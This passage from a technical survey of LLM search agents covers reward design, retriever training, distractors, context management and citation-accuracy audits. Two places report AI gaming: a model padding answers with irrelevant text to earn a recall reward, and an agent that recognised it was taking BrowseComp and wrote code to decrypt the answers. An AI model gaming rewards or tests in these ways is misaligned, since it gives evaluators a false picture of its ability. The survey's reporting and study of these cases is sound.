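Zhao and colleagues compared IGPO with outcome-only training using the same data and code. They trained three models, two of them with two formats for search calls. One was Search-R1's own format and the other, Hermes, was a standard tool-call format. The last row of the table comes from *CAFE*, whose researchers first trained the model on demonstrations. Its benchmarks differ, so the comparison is within each row:

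| Starting model | Call format | Outcome reward only | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Search-R1 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after imitation | *CAFE*'s own | 49.7% | 50.4% |

IGPO was within 1.5 points of the outcome reward in four rows and far behind in two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's estimate of the answer's probability is too noisy to be a useful reward. In the worst case, the model learned to search exactly once per question. *CAFE*'s own method, which lets the model request criticism during a search, reached 52.5%.

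The outcome reward alone had the highest average in three of Zhao and colleagues' five settings. Two other methods that assign credit more finely, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, each had the highest average in one. Developers of per-step methods often report larger gains. In *TIPS*, for instance, Xie and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in average exact match over training with PPO, the algorithm behind Search-R1's main results. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more persuasive because they had no method of their own to promote, but it covers only small models and a local copy of Wikipedia.

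They also found that better answers did not always come from better queries. At each step of 2,000 new questions, they compared the trained model's query with one that the untrained model wrote from the same search history. Outcome-only training lowered the share of supporting documents found from 41.7% to 37.2%, while GiGPO raised it from 40.0% to 49.6%. Rewarding every step seems to have encouraged extra searches, since 40% of the documents that the IGPO model retrieved had already come up in earlier steps, compared with 4% for outcome-only training.

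An outcome reward is a sensible starting point for a model that can already search in the required format. A step-level check like HiPRAG's is worth trying when the developer wants to correct a particular fault, such as needless searching.

### Padding an answer to earn the reward

Exact match is strict, so some researchers reward partly correct answers. Wu, Guan and colleagues first tried recall, the share of words in the expected answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the expected answer is "Herbert Hoover", a list of every American president earns the full reward. During training, the model added more and more irrelevant text to its answers. They scored well on recall, but another language model judged many more of them wrong.

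The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{\text{answer length}}{8 \times \text{expected length}},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

Answers became much shorter, but the model still listed several possibilities. This worked because the formula applies no penalty until an answer is eight times as long as the expected one. If each word counts as one token, a model could give the first and last names of eight presidents, including Hoover, and keep the full reward. Listing sixteen would reduce the reward by only 0.2.

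Wu, Guan and colleagues finally used a 72-billion-parameter model to mark each answer right or wrong, and used those marks as the reward. Training with this reward produced scores 34.7 points higher than the recall reward and 19.5 points higher than the length penalty. The same model judged the answers for these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge tends to accept.

### Partial credit for small models

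Token F1 combines recall with precision, the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the expected one. It gives partial credit but penalises padding. For a list of eight presidents' full names, recall is 1 and precision is 2/16, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.125}{1 + 0.125} \approx 0.22$$

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared this reward with exact match on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it three times with each reward, changing the random seed each time, and measured exact matches on seven benchmarks:

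| Reward | Average at equal training length | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 24.9% to 30.1% |
| Token F1 | 30.5% | 28.3% to 31.8% |
| Token F1, with at least 0.1 for correct format | 30.7% | 29.2% to 32.2% |

The untrained model scored 9.2%. Training on exact matches produced the fewest exact matches for every seed. The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns nothing when all attempts at a question get the same reward. Early in training, the model was right about 5% of the time. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail with probability

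$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so about three quarters of the questions would teach it nothing. Since some questions are harder than others, the actual share was probably higher. F1 can still rank five wrong answers if some contain part of the right one. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how rewards varied within each group, so they could not test this directly.

The exact-match models also ended more runs without an answer. On multi-step questions, this happened in 22.8% of their runs, compared with 12.7% for the F1 models and 5.0% for the F1 models with the format reward.

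With only three runs per reward, the result could be due to chance. If the rewards made no difference, the same one of the three rewards would still come last for every seed about 11% of the time. One exact-match run also recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% with longer training, so exact match may just need more training. Jayadas and colleagues picked the best version of each model using the same benchmarks they reported, which raises all the scores somewhat.

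Results with larger models are mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite one experiment in which F1 did better with a 7-billion-parameter model, and another in which it did worse with a model of at least 3 billion parameters because the model stopped giving answers. Partial credit seems most useful when a model rarely gets an answer exactly right, but developers should check that the model keeps answering.

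### Making questions and search results for training

Reinforcement learning needs many questions with reliable answers. *MaskSearch* generates them by hiding one to four names, dates, numbers or terms in a Wikipedia paragraph and asking the model to find the missing items by searching. The original paragraph supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them. Training on these puzzles before ordinary questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 67.7 to 71.0. The scores measure recall, which an experiment in the paper showed is easy to inflate, though the final models were trained with the judge's reward rather than one based on recall. A model may also remember a well-known paragraph and fill the gaps without searching.

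Searches are another expense. If a model attempts 9,000 questions five times each and searches twice per attempt, it makes 90,000 searches. At $5 per thousand, those searches cost $450, and a hundred such experiments cost $45,000. Zhao and colleagues, who trained about a hundred models, used a local corpus because of the cost of web search.

Training with a simulated search engine avoids search API fees. In ZeroSearch, a 2025 method from Alibaba, a language model writes documents like those a search might return. The developer can prompt this model for useful or misleading documents and make the results gradually worse during training. The simulator needs its own computing power, and it may invent facts or write cleaner pages than those on the web.

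The quality of the search engine affects what the model learns. Jin, Yoon and colleagues found that a model trained with random search results learned to avoid searching. A model trained with BM25 searched often but less efficiently, and training was more stable with stronger dense retrievers.

### Retrievers trained for agents

Most of these methods leave the retriever unchanged. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains it for the queries that agents write. For each query in a run, the existing retriever supplies 20 candidate passages, and a large language model scores their relevance from 0 to 100. The agent then continues from the same point separately with each passage until it gives a final answer. Passages that lead to a correct answer rank first, with relevance breaking ties. The top passage becomes the positive example for training if it led to a correct answer and scored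 at least 60 for relevance, and lower-ranked passages become negative examples.

The new retriever helps train a better agent, whose queries then train the next retriever. Two rounds of this helped, but a third did not. The resulting agent averaged 45.0% accuracy with the new retriever, compared with 41.7% with E5, the general-purpose retriever that the researchers started from. The gain was about two points with two other agents, which is a fairer estimate because neither had trained with the new retriever. Training takes a lot of compute, since every query can require 20 continuations.

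Alam, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Critic-R*, use a cheaper signal. After reading search results, an agent often writes that it still lacks some fact. A second model, the critic, uses this reaction to decide whether the results were good enough, and rewrites the query if they were not. Rejected passages become negative examples and accepted ones become positive examples, but only from runs that end in a correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions, with the same agent throughout and no critic during the test:

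| Retriever | One passage per search | Three passages | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella, general-purpose | 34.7% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| Agentic-R | 36.7% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| Trained with Critic-R | 37.9% | 41.3% | 42.7% |

The Critic-R retriever was best in each column, but its lead over Stella fell from 3.2 points to 1.2 as the agent received more passages. Giving the agent five of Stella's passages instead of one added 6.8 points without training, so this is worth trying first if the context window has room. The comparison with Agentic-R is imperfect because Agentic-R started from E5 and the Critic-R retriever started from Stella.

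### How well agents search now

The questions in these experiments are fairly easy to answer by searching. Zhao and colleagues note that eight searches are almost always enough. Raising the limit from four searches to 32 in both training and testing lowered the scores of three of their four methods by about five points. Harder benchmarks require much more persistent searching.

OpenAI released BrowseComp, the source of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, in April 2025. The question writers usually started with a fact and wrote a question that gave several vague clues to it, so that the answer would be hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. The reasoning model o1 reached 9.9% without browsing, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent reached 51.5%. People who had not written the questions gave up on about 71% of them after two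 hours of searching.

Scores rose quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, or 86.8% with several agents working together. In March, OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Each company used its own search tools, harness and amount of compute, so small differences between companies' scores are weak evidence about the models themselves.

Agents tested on the live web can also find a benchmark's answers there. Researchers quote questions and answers in papers, and others post copies of the data. An agent that searches for a distinctive phrase from a question may find one of these pages and copy the answer without solving the problem. Keeping the questions out of the model's training data does not prevent this, because the agent finds the answer during the test.

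OpenAI encrypted the published BrowseComp answers, but the decryption method is also public. When Anthropic examined its multi-agent run in March 2026, it found nine questions for which Claude Opus 4.6 had come across leaked answers. On two others, the model inferred that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp, and wrote code to decrypt the answers. Correcting for these cases lowered the score only from 86.8% to 86.6%.

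The size of the effect depends on the number of leaks and on how many questions the agent would otherwise get wrong. If an agent can truly answer a share $s$ of the questions, and it finds leaked answers for a random share $c$, its reported score is

$$s + c(1-s)$$

Leaks add 0.15 points when $s = 0.85$ and $c = 0.01$, and 10 points when $s = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$. Real leaks may not be random, since an agent stuck on a hard question searches longer and has more chances to find a leak.

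Developers can block pages known to contain answers, but new copies keep appearing. A fixed corpus such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps those pages out of the search results, though a model may still have seen the answers in training.

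## How retrieved text changes the answer

An agent can retrieve the right page and still give the wrong answer. This happened 59 times in Li and colleagues' comparison on BrowseComp-Plus. The harness adds the page to a context that already holds many other results, and the surrounding text can affect how the model uses the page.

### Distractors

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how easily an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question $q$ and a passage $p$ that did not contain the answer, with instructions to write "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

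$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A passage that scored above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor, and one that scored below 0.2 as a weak one. The researchers then put one distractor next to a passage that did contain the answer, tried both orders, and averaged the results. The table shows the accuracy of four models on Natural Questions with the right passage alone, and how many points each lost when a distractor stood beside it:

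| Model | Accuracy, right passage alone | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 point | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 8.7 points |

One hard distractor lowered the accuracy of all seven models in the test by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model lost almost as much as one with a ninth of its parameters. Passages that misled one model also tended to mislead the others.

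A passage can mislead a model even when it labels a claim as false. Falcon 3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Better retrieval can make the irrelevant results more misleading. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting than those further down, and that a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting. The irrelevant passages that a good reranker still ranks highly are the ones that look most like an answer. A reranker also moves relevant passages up, so it may still improve the answers overall.

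Distractors probably do less harm when several passages contain the answer. In a test from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models received five passages. Replacing two with hard distractors lowered exact matches among the questions the models answered from 56.9% to 54.9%.

Training on hard distractors helps, but it may also teach a model to answer from memory when its passages don't contain the answer. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 32.0% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when none of its passages contained the answer, up from 12.8%. Those answers must have come mostly from memory. A firm that wants answers only from its own files would prefer the model to abstain.

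### Position in the context

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used a document best when it came at the beginning or end of a long context. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They supplied 20 documents with each question and tried the one containing the answer in five positions. On 500 English questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions. The difference was 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied more in Arabic, by 6.2 points.

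GPT-5.2's best and worst scores across the five positions differ by 2.1 points, or about ten questions, and some difference would appear by chance even if position had no effect. However, the other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset, so they were probably easier to dismiss than real search results.

Position mattered far more in a test where the surrounding text resembled the question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end of the context or in the middle, among other unanswered maths problems. With 8,000 tokens of text and 50 problems per condition, moving the problem to the middle lowered accuracy from 100% to 44% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from 100% to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 98% to 78% for Kimi-K2.6. In the older models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle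 position matched the answer to another problem in the context.

This experiment moved the question, while *Lost in the Middle* moved the evidence. A model surrounded by unanswered problems may have trouble telling which one to solve. The result could still matter for agents, because the user's question usually comes near the start and search results pile up after it. Repeating the problem at the end restored accuracy to within four points of normal for all nine models. A harness could repeat the user's question after a long set of results with few extra tokens, although the researchers did not test this in a search agent.

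A passage's position may also matter less in ordinary search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found only marginal position effects in practical RAG, where the favoured positions can hold distractors as well as useful passages. For a large current model, removing distractors is probably a better use of a developer's time than reordering the results.

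### The effect of length alone

Long contexts can lower accuracy even when nothing in them is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence first, then filler, then the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

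When the filler was 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on the maths. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems, but the paper's table lists identical results for it on two unrelated tasks, which suggests a copying error. The evidence that length alone lowers scores is therefore stronger for the small models than for the large ones.

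Asking GPT-4o to recite the relevant evidence before answering improved its score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. An agent can do something similar by copying the key lines from its search results before it writes the answer.

Newer models also get worse as their input gets longer, at very different rates. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on contexts of 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower for the full range than for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of this loss comes from missing text, because the test cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window.

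The loss also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding requested text fell from 88.2 to 47.3 over the longer range, but it still scored 98.0 for learning from examples in the context. *LEAPS* (2026), which covers 30 models including GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, also reports significant losses with length in learning patterns and tracking things that change. An agent that has to update its picture of a case as documents come in needs to track such changes.

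### Relevant passages that are not enough

A passage can be about the right person, place and event and still lack the fact needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a person or a model can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

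Gemini labeled whether each question's context was sufficient, which made it possible to separate failures of retrieval from failures of reading. In Musique, a set of multi-step questions, 55.4% came with insufficient context. Models often answered these wrongly instead of abstaining, and they also made mistakes when the context was sufficient.

Retrieval made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this change is welcome because the models could answer more questions, but retrieval can do harm when the context is insufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) quotes an earlier measurement in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without any context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

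Leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient, because they had memorized the answer or the missing part of it, or guessed correctly between two options. Blocking every such answer would therefore block many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's self-rated confidence to predict errors, and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

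Retrieved text can support some parts of a question more than others, so a single yes-or-no label does not suit the whole question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested models on three-part questions about subjects such as immigration and university admission, with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and point out gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama also withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

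The models still sometimes overstated the material. For example, one passage said that most programmes required an English score of 6.5, and a model answered that the required score was 6.5. The measured error rate depends on the judge. With the added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to the covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers. The pilot had 30 cases, all written by one author, but the instruction takes little effort to try.

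Retrieval can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the model is safe on its own and the retrieved documents are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, which compared eleven models with and without retrieval. Developers should therefore test refusals with search turned on.

### When sources disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each. The researchers defined several kinds of disagreement and how a good answer should handle each one. Annotators with expertise in linguistics then read the results and labelled each question with the kind that applied. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, responded in the expected way:

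| How the sources differ | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies the conflict first | Model receives the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | Answer directly | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different but compatible answers | Combine them | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| By date or error | Use the current or reliable source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| By opinion or research finding | Summarise the sides neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

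Differences of opinion were the type of conflict Gemini handled worst, and its answers usually failed by presenting only one side or favouring one. It did much better when given the correct conflict class, so it could write a balanced answer but often failed to identify when a question called for one. Even the best model in the study classified conflicts correctly only 65.3% of the time.

Differences in date remained difficult even when the model was given the class. A model asked how many people had visited the International Space Station should give the latest figure and label any older figure it mentions as old. One response instead presented a figure from May 2022 and another source's higher figure as competing claims. Search results do not always include a publication date, which makes such mistakes harder to avoid.

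The table provides almost no evidence about errors, because only five of the 458 questions involved one. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top results. Their questions therefore don't show how models respond to planted falsehoods.

Checking citations would miss many of these failures, because an answer can accurately cite an outdated page. With the ordinary prompt, the search results supported 96.2% of Gemini's factual sentences, but only 68.3% of its responses handled the disagreement as expected.

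A neutral summary is also the wrong response to some scientific disagreements. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of 3,602 questions, reviewers chose the conclusion with the stronger support when studies conflicted, for example by preferring a randomised trial to preliminary findings. That judgement helps a patient who asks whether a drug works more than an even-handed list of studies would. Recognising a conflict can also be hard. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking contest in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

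A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. The model should normally follow the passage if it is newer or comes from a firm's own records. Following retrieved text is risky when the documents are old, as Lewis and colleagues showed when they ran their 2020 system with an outdated index. If the passage contains a mistake, the model's memory may be the better source.

The *Prompt-Based Abstention* study tested how small models handle misleading evidence. It replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages that contained no answer, so the model was supposed to abstain. According to Mohammadi, an instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A small model may lack the background knowledge to flag the altered passage as doubtful. A larger one could report that the passage conflicts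 with its background knowledge and search for a second source.

### How errors build up over a long run

In an agent, a misreading also affects the searches that follow. Suppose the agent looking for the Ashdown Paper contract finds a renewal from 2017 and takes it for the original agreement of 2014. It then searches for the head of purchasing in 2017, finds a staff list, and names the wrong person. The staff list is accurate, and the agent can cite it. Nothing in the later results reveals the mistake, because the agent chose its queries assuming the date was right.

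As failed searches accumulate, they can also lead a model to give up or guess. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how lengthy runs end in four open-weight models. On 100 BrowseComp questions, one of these models, GLM-4.7, answered 33.8% correctly. In 58.2% of its runs, it gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt, often long before its context window was full. Asking it to continue, up to twice per run, reduced that share only to 57.8%.

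A second model labelled each step as making progress or not. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps generally ended more often with the agent giving up or expressing doubt. Hard questions would produce the same pattern, since they cause both failed searches and wrong answers. However, the agents also gave up or expressed doubt on questions they had answered correctly in four of five attempts. Removing old results from the context helped, which is better evidence that the accumulated text was part of the problem.

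### Truncating, clearing and summarising

A harness can limit this build-up in three ways. Truncation shortens each result as it arrives, which may cut off the part with the answer. Clearing replaces old results with short placeholders, so the model can see that it ran a search but has to repeat it to read the text again. Summarisation has the model condense the earlier history. This keeps the most important findings but can preserve a mistake without the text that would reveal it.

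Li and colleagues tested five combinations on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using GPT-5.4 nano with direct access to the files:

| Level | What the harness did | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 72% | 28.5 | $0.072 |
| 1 | Cut each result to 50,000 characters | 75% | 29.0 | $0.072 |
| 2 | Cut each result to 20,000 characters | 69% | 30.0 | $0.059 |
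| 3 | Level 2, plus clearing old results | 77% | 36.9 | $0.111 |
| 4 | Level 3, plus summarisation | 73% | 35.4 | $0.102 |

Clearing began once the results totaled more than 240,000 characters, and it left the latest 12 turns unchanged. If the context was still too long, level 4 replaced the older history with a summary and kept the latest 20,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of forgetting works best, but the differences are too small to show this. With 100 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error of one score is

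$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points. For the difference between two independent scores, it is about 6 points. The largest gap in the table, between 69% and 77%, is only 1.3 times that. Using the same questions at every level probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but picking out the best and worst of five levels makes a large gap more likely by chance. If the scores were independent, a five-point gap would need nearly 600 questions to exceed the usual 95% margin. BrowseComp-Plus has 830.

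Xia and colleagues provide stronger evidence that managing the context helps. They compared several methods on three benchmarks, with five runs of each experiment. The table shows average accuracy over the three benchmarks and the number of tool calls per question on BrowseComp:

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3.5 | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Calls, Qwen3.5 | Calls, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 51.8% | 21.7 | 27.7 |
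| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Clear all but the last result at a set length | 60.3% | 59.5% | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% | 40.5 | 50.3 |
| Keep the last three turns and summarise | 62.9% | 60.2% | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| Use sub-agents that return summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% | 57.4 | 65.8 |

Every method beat keeping everything by about 5 to 10 points. The agents also made roughly two to three times as many tool calls on BrowseComp, so much of the gain probably comes from searching for longer instead of giving up. Some then searched for too long, and with summarisation at a set length, Qwen3.5 ended 38% of its BrowseComp runs without an answer.

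Sub-agents gave the best result for Qwen3.5 and the smallest improvement for GLM-4.7, so a developer should test them with the model they plan to use. Clearing old results is a simpler starting point, because it improved both models and needed fewer calls than summarisation at a set length or sub-agents.

Another option is to run the agent several times from the beginning and take a majority vote, since mistakes in one run don't carry over to the next. Xia and colleagues raised the vote's average accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4% for Qwen3.5, and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7, by first discarding the runs in which the agent gave up or expressed doubt. The developer pays for every run, including the discarded ones.

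## Whether citations support the claims

After searching, an agent writes an answer with citations so that readers can check it. The answer is grounded if the retrieved text supports it, but having citations does not guarantee this. A claim may be false, the cited page may not exist or may not support the claim, and the model may have produced the claim without using the page.

These failures can occur separately. The table shows four possible answers to the question of when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, which was in 1932:

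| Answer and citation | Claim is true | Page exists | Page supports claim | Model used page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932", with a web address that the model made up | yes | no | no | no |
| "1934", a guess, with a page about the steelwork | no | yes | no | no |
| "1934", a guess, with a page that has the same mistake | no | yes | yes | no |
| The year construction began, which the model misread on the cited page | no | yes | no | yes |

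The last two properties both require that the page exist. They are also harder to check. A program can test a link in a second, but testing support requires comparing the page with the claim, and finding out whether the model used the page requires an experiment. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds the requirement that the source suit the reader's situation. For example, a trial in healthy adults may support a claim about a dose but still be a poor guide for a pregnant patient.

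### Citation recall and precision

Most audits measure support, in two ways:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an answer makes 10 statements and has 12 citations. If the citations support 8 of the statements, recall is 8/10, or 0.80. If 9 of the 12 citations support the statement they are attached to, precision is 9/12, or 0.75. An uncited statement lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. A model that attached every page it had read to every statement might get high recall but would have very low precision. A false claim counts as a success on both measures if the cited page contains the same mistake.

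In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used these measures in the first audit of search products that write answers. They sent 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023, and people judged the citations. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. When a sentence made two claims, such as that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and a different source supported each claim, both sources counted as good citations.

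Answers that the judges found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The correlation was −0.96, but it appears to compare averages for only four products. Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the text less relevant to the question.

### Audits of news and medical answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised an audit of news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 31% of the answers had a significant sourcing problem and 20% a significant accuracy problem. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot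 and Perplexity. The average for those three was about 18%.

These percentages count whole answers, so they are not comparable with citation recall. They also include answers that gave no sources. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made correct attribution harder than in ordinary use.

In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini cited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme was satire, so even the right link would have led to an unsuitable source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many readers would miss such a mistake.

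The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. The share of its own sample with any significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one.

SourceCheckup, a medical evaluation, compared the statements in models' answers with the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the results as showing that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents.

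### Audits of research agents

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Just over half were debate questions, and experts in various fields contributed the rest. A language model judged which sources supported which statements. These are the results for the research modes:

| System | Sources per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation precision |
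|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |

YouChat listed the most sources, yet about three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. About 15% of the cited pages were behind paywalls or otherwise unavailable to the judge, so some of these statements may have been counted as unsupported only because the judge couldn't read the pages that supported them.

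There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The paper's text gives Gemini's precision as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Three different measures for GPT-5 are all 87.5%, which would be a surprising coincidence. GPT-5's answers averaged 142 statements, and checking each one against every source for 303 questions would take roughly 785,000 judgements. The paper reports about 80,000 for the whole study. The audit is reasonable evidence that unsupported statements were common and that products differed, but not of how much they differed.

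Newer models almost always cite working, relevant pages, but those pages often fail to support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and had a language model check each citation. Six of the results were:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
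| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The paper calls the last measure factual accuracy, but the judge compared each claim only with the cited page, so a true claim with the wrong citation would fail.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls. As it rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claim fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, which would fit the evidence that long contexts lower accuracy.

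The scoring method could also explain some of it. The judge tested each page separately, so if a sentence combined facts from three pages, all three citations could fail even though the pages together supported it. Under the 2023 rule, all three would pass. Longer searches probably produce more sentences that combine sources, and so more of these failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

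### Where the errors enter

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise pages, researchers turn this material into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A claim can lose its citation or change meaning at any of these steps.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They compared each agent's output with its input to find the step where an error began. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

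In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had a problem, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes and 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences. But the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. It wrote every sentence of those reports, and many of the researchers' errors probably never reached them.

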